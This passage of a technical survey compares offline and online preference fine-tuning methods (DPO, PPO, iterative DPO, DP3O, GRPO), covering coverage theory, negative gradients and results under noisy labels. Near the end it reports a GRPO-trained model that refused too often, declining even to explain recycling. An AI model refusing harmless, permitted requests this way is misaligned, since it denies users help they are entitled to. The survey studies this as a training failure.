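One theoretical explanation for PPO's lead concerns coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the answers a policy might give. Suppose a model wrote a dataset of 1,000 answers, of which about 500 name Ramaphosa, 490 name Zuma and 10 name Mbeki. This data is good for judging a policy that always answers Ramaphosa but poor for judging one that always answers Mbeki.

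Raheja and Pochhi express this as a bound on the average ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and its probability under $\mu$, the source of the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\le C$$

The ratio is $1/0.5=2$ for the policy that always answers Ramaphosa and $1/0.01=100$ for the one that always answers Mbeki. Global coverage requires the bound to hold for every policy, so $C$ must be at least 100. Partial coverage requires it only for the best policy, so a $C$ of about 2 is enough if that policy nearly always answers Ramaphosa. If the source never names Mbeki, no $C$ satisfies global coverage, but partial coverage is unaffected.

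Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (2024) that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Zhou and colleagues' guarantees for noisy labels have a similar gap.

The KL penalty explains the difference better than exploration does. PPO penalizes the policy for moving toward Mbeki, whereas the DPO loss does not, as the earlier example with three presidents showed. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration, since an online method can try answers that are missing from the data. That is part of the reason, but the reward model that scores the Mbeki answer has learned nothing specific about Mbeki, so its score may be wrong.

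Song and colleagues' own remedy fits this explanation. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps DPO's loss on the labeled pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers that the policy generates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no reward model, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities. Song and colleagues report that it outperforms DPO, so some of the benefit of fresh answers doesn't require judging them.

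### The same loss with fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the gap by running IPO in two ways. The offline runs used a fixed set of comparisons. The online runs used pairs that the current policy had just written, labeled by a preference model trained on those same comparisons. Both used the same loss and prompts.

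A large gold model labeled all the original comparisons and judged the finished policies, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimization. Here the gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the policies and the preference model had 770 million each.

On all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The online runs reached a higher peak on every dataset and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning doesn't explain the online runs' advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and used only one for the online runs.

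They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This policy was trained on the same answers and labels as the online one, but in a different order. It did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets, but came much closer to the online result on Chatbot Arena. Replaying the pairs in their original order necessarily gave the same result as online training, and light shuffling made it only slightly worse.

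So neither the reward model's labels nor a wider range of answers was enough on most of the datasets. The pairs also had to match what the policy was generating at that point in training. This doesn't refute the coverage theorem, because the saved answers cover the path of one online run, and an offline policy trained on them can still drift toward answers they don't include.

Better answers didn't help either. Tang and colleagues built another dataset from the final online policies' answers, labeled by the gold model, but offline training on it barely improved on the starting model. This is less puzzling given that the IPO loss depends on the contrast between two answers. If both are good, a policy can learn which is slightly better without learning to write either. Data from a source close to the starting policy did help, and training on it resembles the first stage of online training.

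The online policies generated better answers than the offline policies, although they were worse at classifying preferences. Their implicit rewards ranked fewer than half of the original comparisons correctly, compared with 60 to 70% for the offline policies.

According to the paper, the gap persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast two answers. The models were still small by current standards, and all the test prompts came from the training set, so the experiments don't measure how either method handles new prompts.

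### Lowering the probability of bad answers

One advantage of DPO over simple imitation is that it makes rejected answers less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. PPO also has a negative gradient, because developers usually rescale its rewards to average near zero, which makes answers that score below average less likely.

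Tajwar and colleagues sorted methods by whether they use fresh answers and whether they have a negative gradient:

| | Negative gradient | No negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | PPO | Fine-tuning on the best of the policy's own answers |
| Fixed answers | DPO, IPO | Fine-tuning on the chosen answers |

The experiments compared these groups on small artificial problems and on language models trained with AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Fresh answers and negative gradients each improved results, and using both worked better than using either alone.

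Their explanation is that imitation pushes up the probability of every good answer in the data, so each one rises slowly. Methods that sample fresh answers, and some that use a negative gradient, can concentrate on a few good answers and make them more probable quickly. Tajwar and colleagues call the first behavior mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

The size of the benefit depends on how likely the reference model is to write good answers. If it already writes them often, imitation can work well, and fresh answers and a negative gradient may be unnecessary. Fresh answers help most when the best answers are unlikely under the reference model, because the policy can move toward them in steps and train on new answers along the way. A negative gradient helps most when the preference data also differs from what the reference model writes. These conditions can differ between datasets,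 which could explain why published comparisons of the same two methods disagree.

### Fresh answers or better labels?

Online training changes both the answers and the labels, because a reward model's labels replace the original human choices. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that earlier studies gave too much credit to the answers and too little to the reward model.

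They trained Pythia-2.8B on a few thousand prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the source of the true reward. In one version of iterative DPO, a separate reward model labeled the new answers, and in another, the policy's implicit reward labeled them. They also developed DP3O, which trains on the dataset's own answers but mixes each all-or-nothing label with the probability predicted by the reward model. In the South African example, the target might then be an 85% preference for the Ramaphosa answer instead of 100%.

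The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the fine-tuned starting model and one against the chosen answers.

| Labels | Dataset's answers | Policy's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Reward model picks the winner | Not tested | 72.7% |
| Reward model's predicted probability | 68.0% | 74.3% |

New answers without a reward model added 3.5 percentage points, and adding a reward model gained another 5.9. Using the reward model's probabilities on the dataset's own answers gained 4.7 points, about half the distance between DPO and iterative DPO. Both changes therefore helped in this experiment, and the reward model helped at least as much as the new answers. Labels from an explicit reward also worked better in Lin and colleagues' iterative runs.

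DP3O trailed iterative DPO by almost 5 points here, although the abstract describes the two as comparable. It did train faster, taking 1.55 hours compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO, while plain DPO took 0.92. The paper doesn't report how much these win rates vary across repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues' shuffled data seems to contradict this, because it gave poor results on most datasets even though a preference model had labeled it. But the shuffled pairs came from a policy that had moved steadily away from its starting point, so many of them were far from anything the new policy would write. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model had already been fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Good labels may help mainly when the answers are close enough to what the policy would write.

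### When the reward model learns from bad labels

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the labels in Anthropic's data with random ones and trained Pythia-1.4B for three passes. DPO fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on real held-out comparisons rose. The reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing on both the random labels and the held-out comparisons.

They conclude that the implicit reward is a more flexible family of functions, because its output layer has about 103 million parameters and the reward model's has about 2,000. But the rest of the network, which is the same size in both, also trains. An implicit reward adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so it may change faster at the same learning rate. The experiment shows that DPO memorized random labels sooner under these settings, but a reward model might still memorize them with longer training.

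Slower memorization isn't the same as learning the right preference from noisy labels. The next table gives the average win rates after random flips.

| Flipped labels | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

At a flip rate of 30%, both methods with a reward model still beat DPO. At 45%, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than before training. Its answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time, compared with 52% for DPO's.

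The selection step probably explains the collapse. The reward model picked the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, so even a weak leaning in the wrong direction could affect nearly every pair, and the mistake recurred over three rounds. DPO had no such step and hardly changed. The result shows how fresh answers can magnify a reward model's errors, but a flip rate of 45% is extreme, and another reward model trained on equally noisy labels might have leaned the right way by chance.

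### What refreshing the answers repairs

Online and iterative DPO fix the mismatch between the training answers and the policy's own. If the policy begins to name Mbeki, that answer appears in later pairs and the reward model can mark it as worse, which cannot happen in ordinary DPO. A policy that trains only on its own answers is also never directly exposed to the labeled text, which should reduce copying and make membership harder to detect, as with Gao and Yang's synthetic pairs.

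Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can still perform worse than reinforcement learning when the policy is too weak to represent its target. Its loss also has no separate KL penalty. In Xu and colleagues' version, each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, so even the implicit penalty limits only how far the policy moves in one round.

Refreshing the answers also makes the policy depend on a reward model, which offline DPO avoids. The policy can pick up the reward model's errors, its bias toward long answers and any planted preference it has learned. Asking people to label the new answers would avoid this and add new information about what they want, but it costs more.

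### Combining direct methods with reinforcement learning

Meta used both approaches in Llama 3 (2024). It ran several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO, and collected new human comparisons of its latest models' answers between rounds. This kept DPO's data close to the policy without relying on a reward model for the labels.

The Allen Institute for AI used a different sequence for Tulu 3 in 2024, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3 followed the same order in 2025. Tulu 3's recipe uses preference data in the DPO stage, and the final stage rewards correct answers. A model trained with "DPO followed by reinforcement learning" may therefore never have trained against a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

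In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. In mathematics, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 21% to 72%. In safety training, where the reward came from a learned model, GRPO did worse than DPO. The overall score in the table averages resistance to harmful requests with general ability.

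| Model | DPO | GRPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 38.2 |

The smaller GRPO policy refused too often, even declining to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the reward model, but the two methods also used different data. DPO trained on pairs of refusals and compliant answers, while the reward model had trained on older collections of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The result is a reason for caution about reusing a reward model trained on other data, but it can't establish that DPO makes better use of a given set of comparisons.

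Their hybrid loss combines reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers with a direct loss on labeled pairs, so that the pairs keep influencing the policy even if the reward model is wrong. They tried six versions, each based on a different measure of the distance between good and bad answers. The hybrid beat the direct loss alone in four of the six with the 7-billion-parameter model, but in only two with the smaller model, where it beat reinforcement learning alone in all six.
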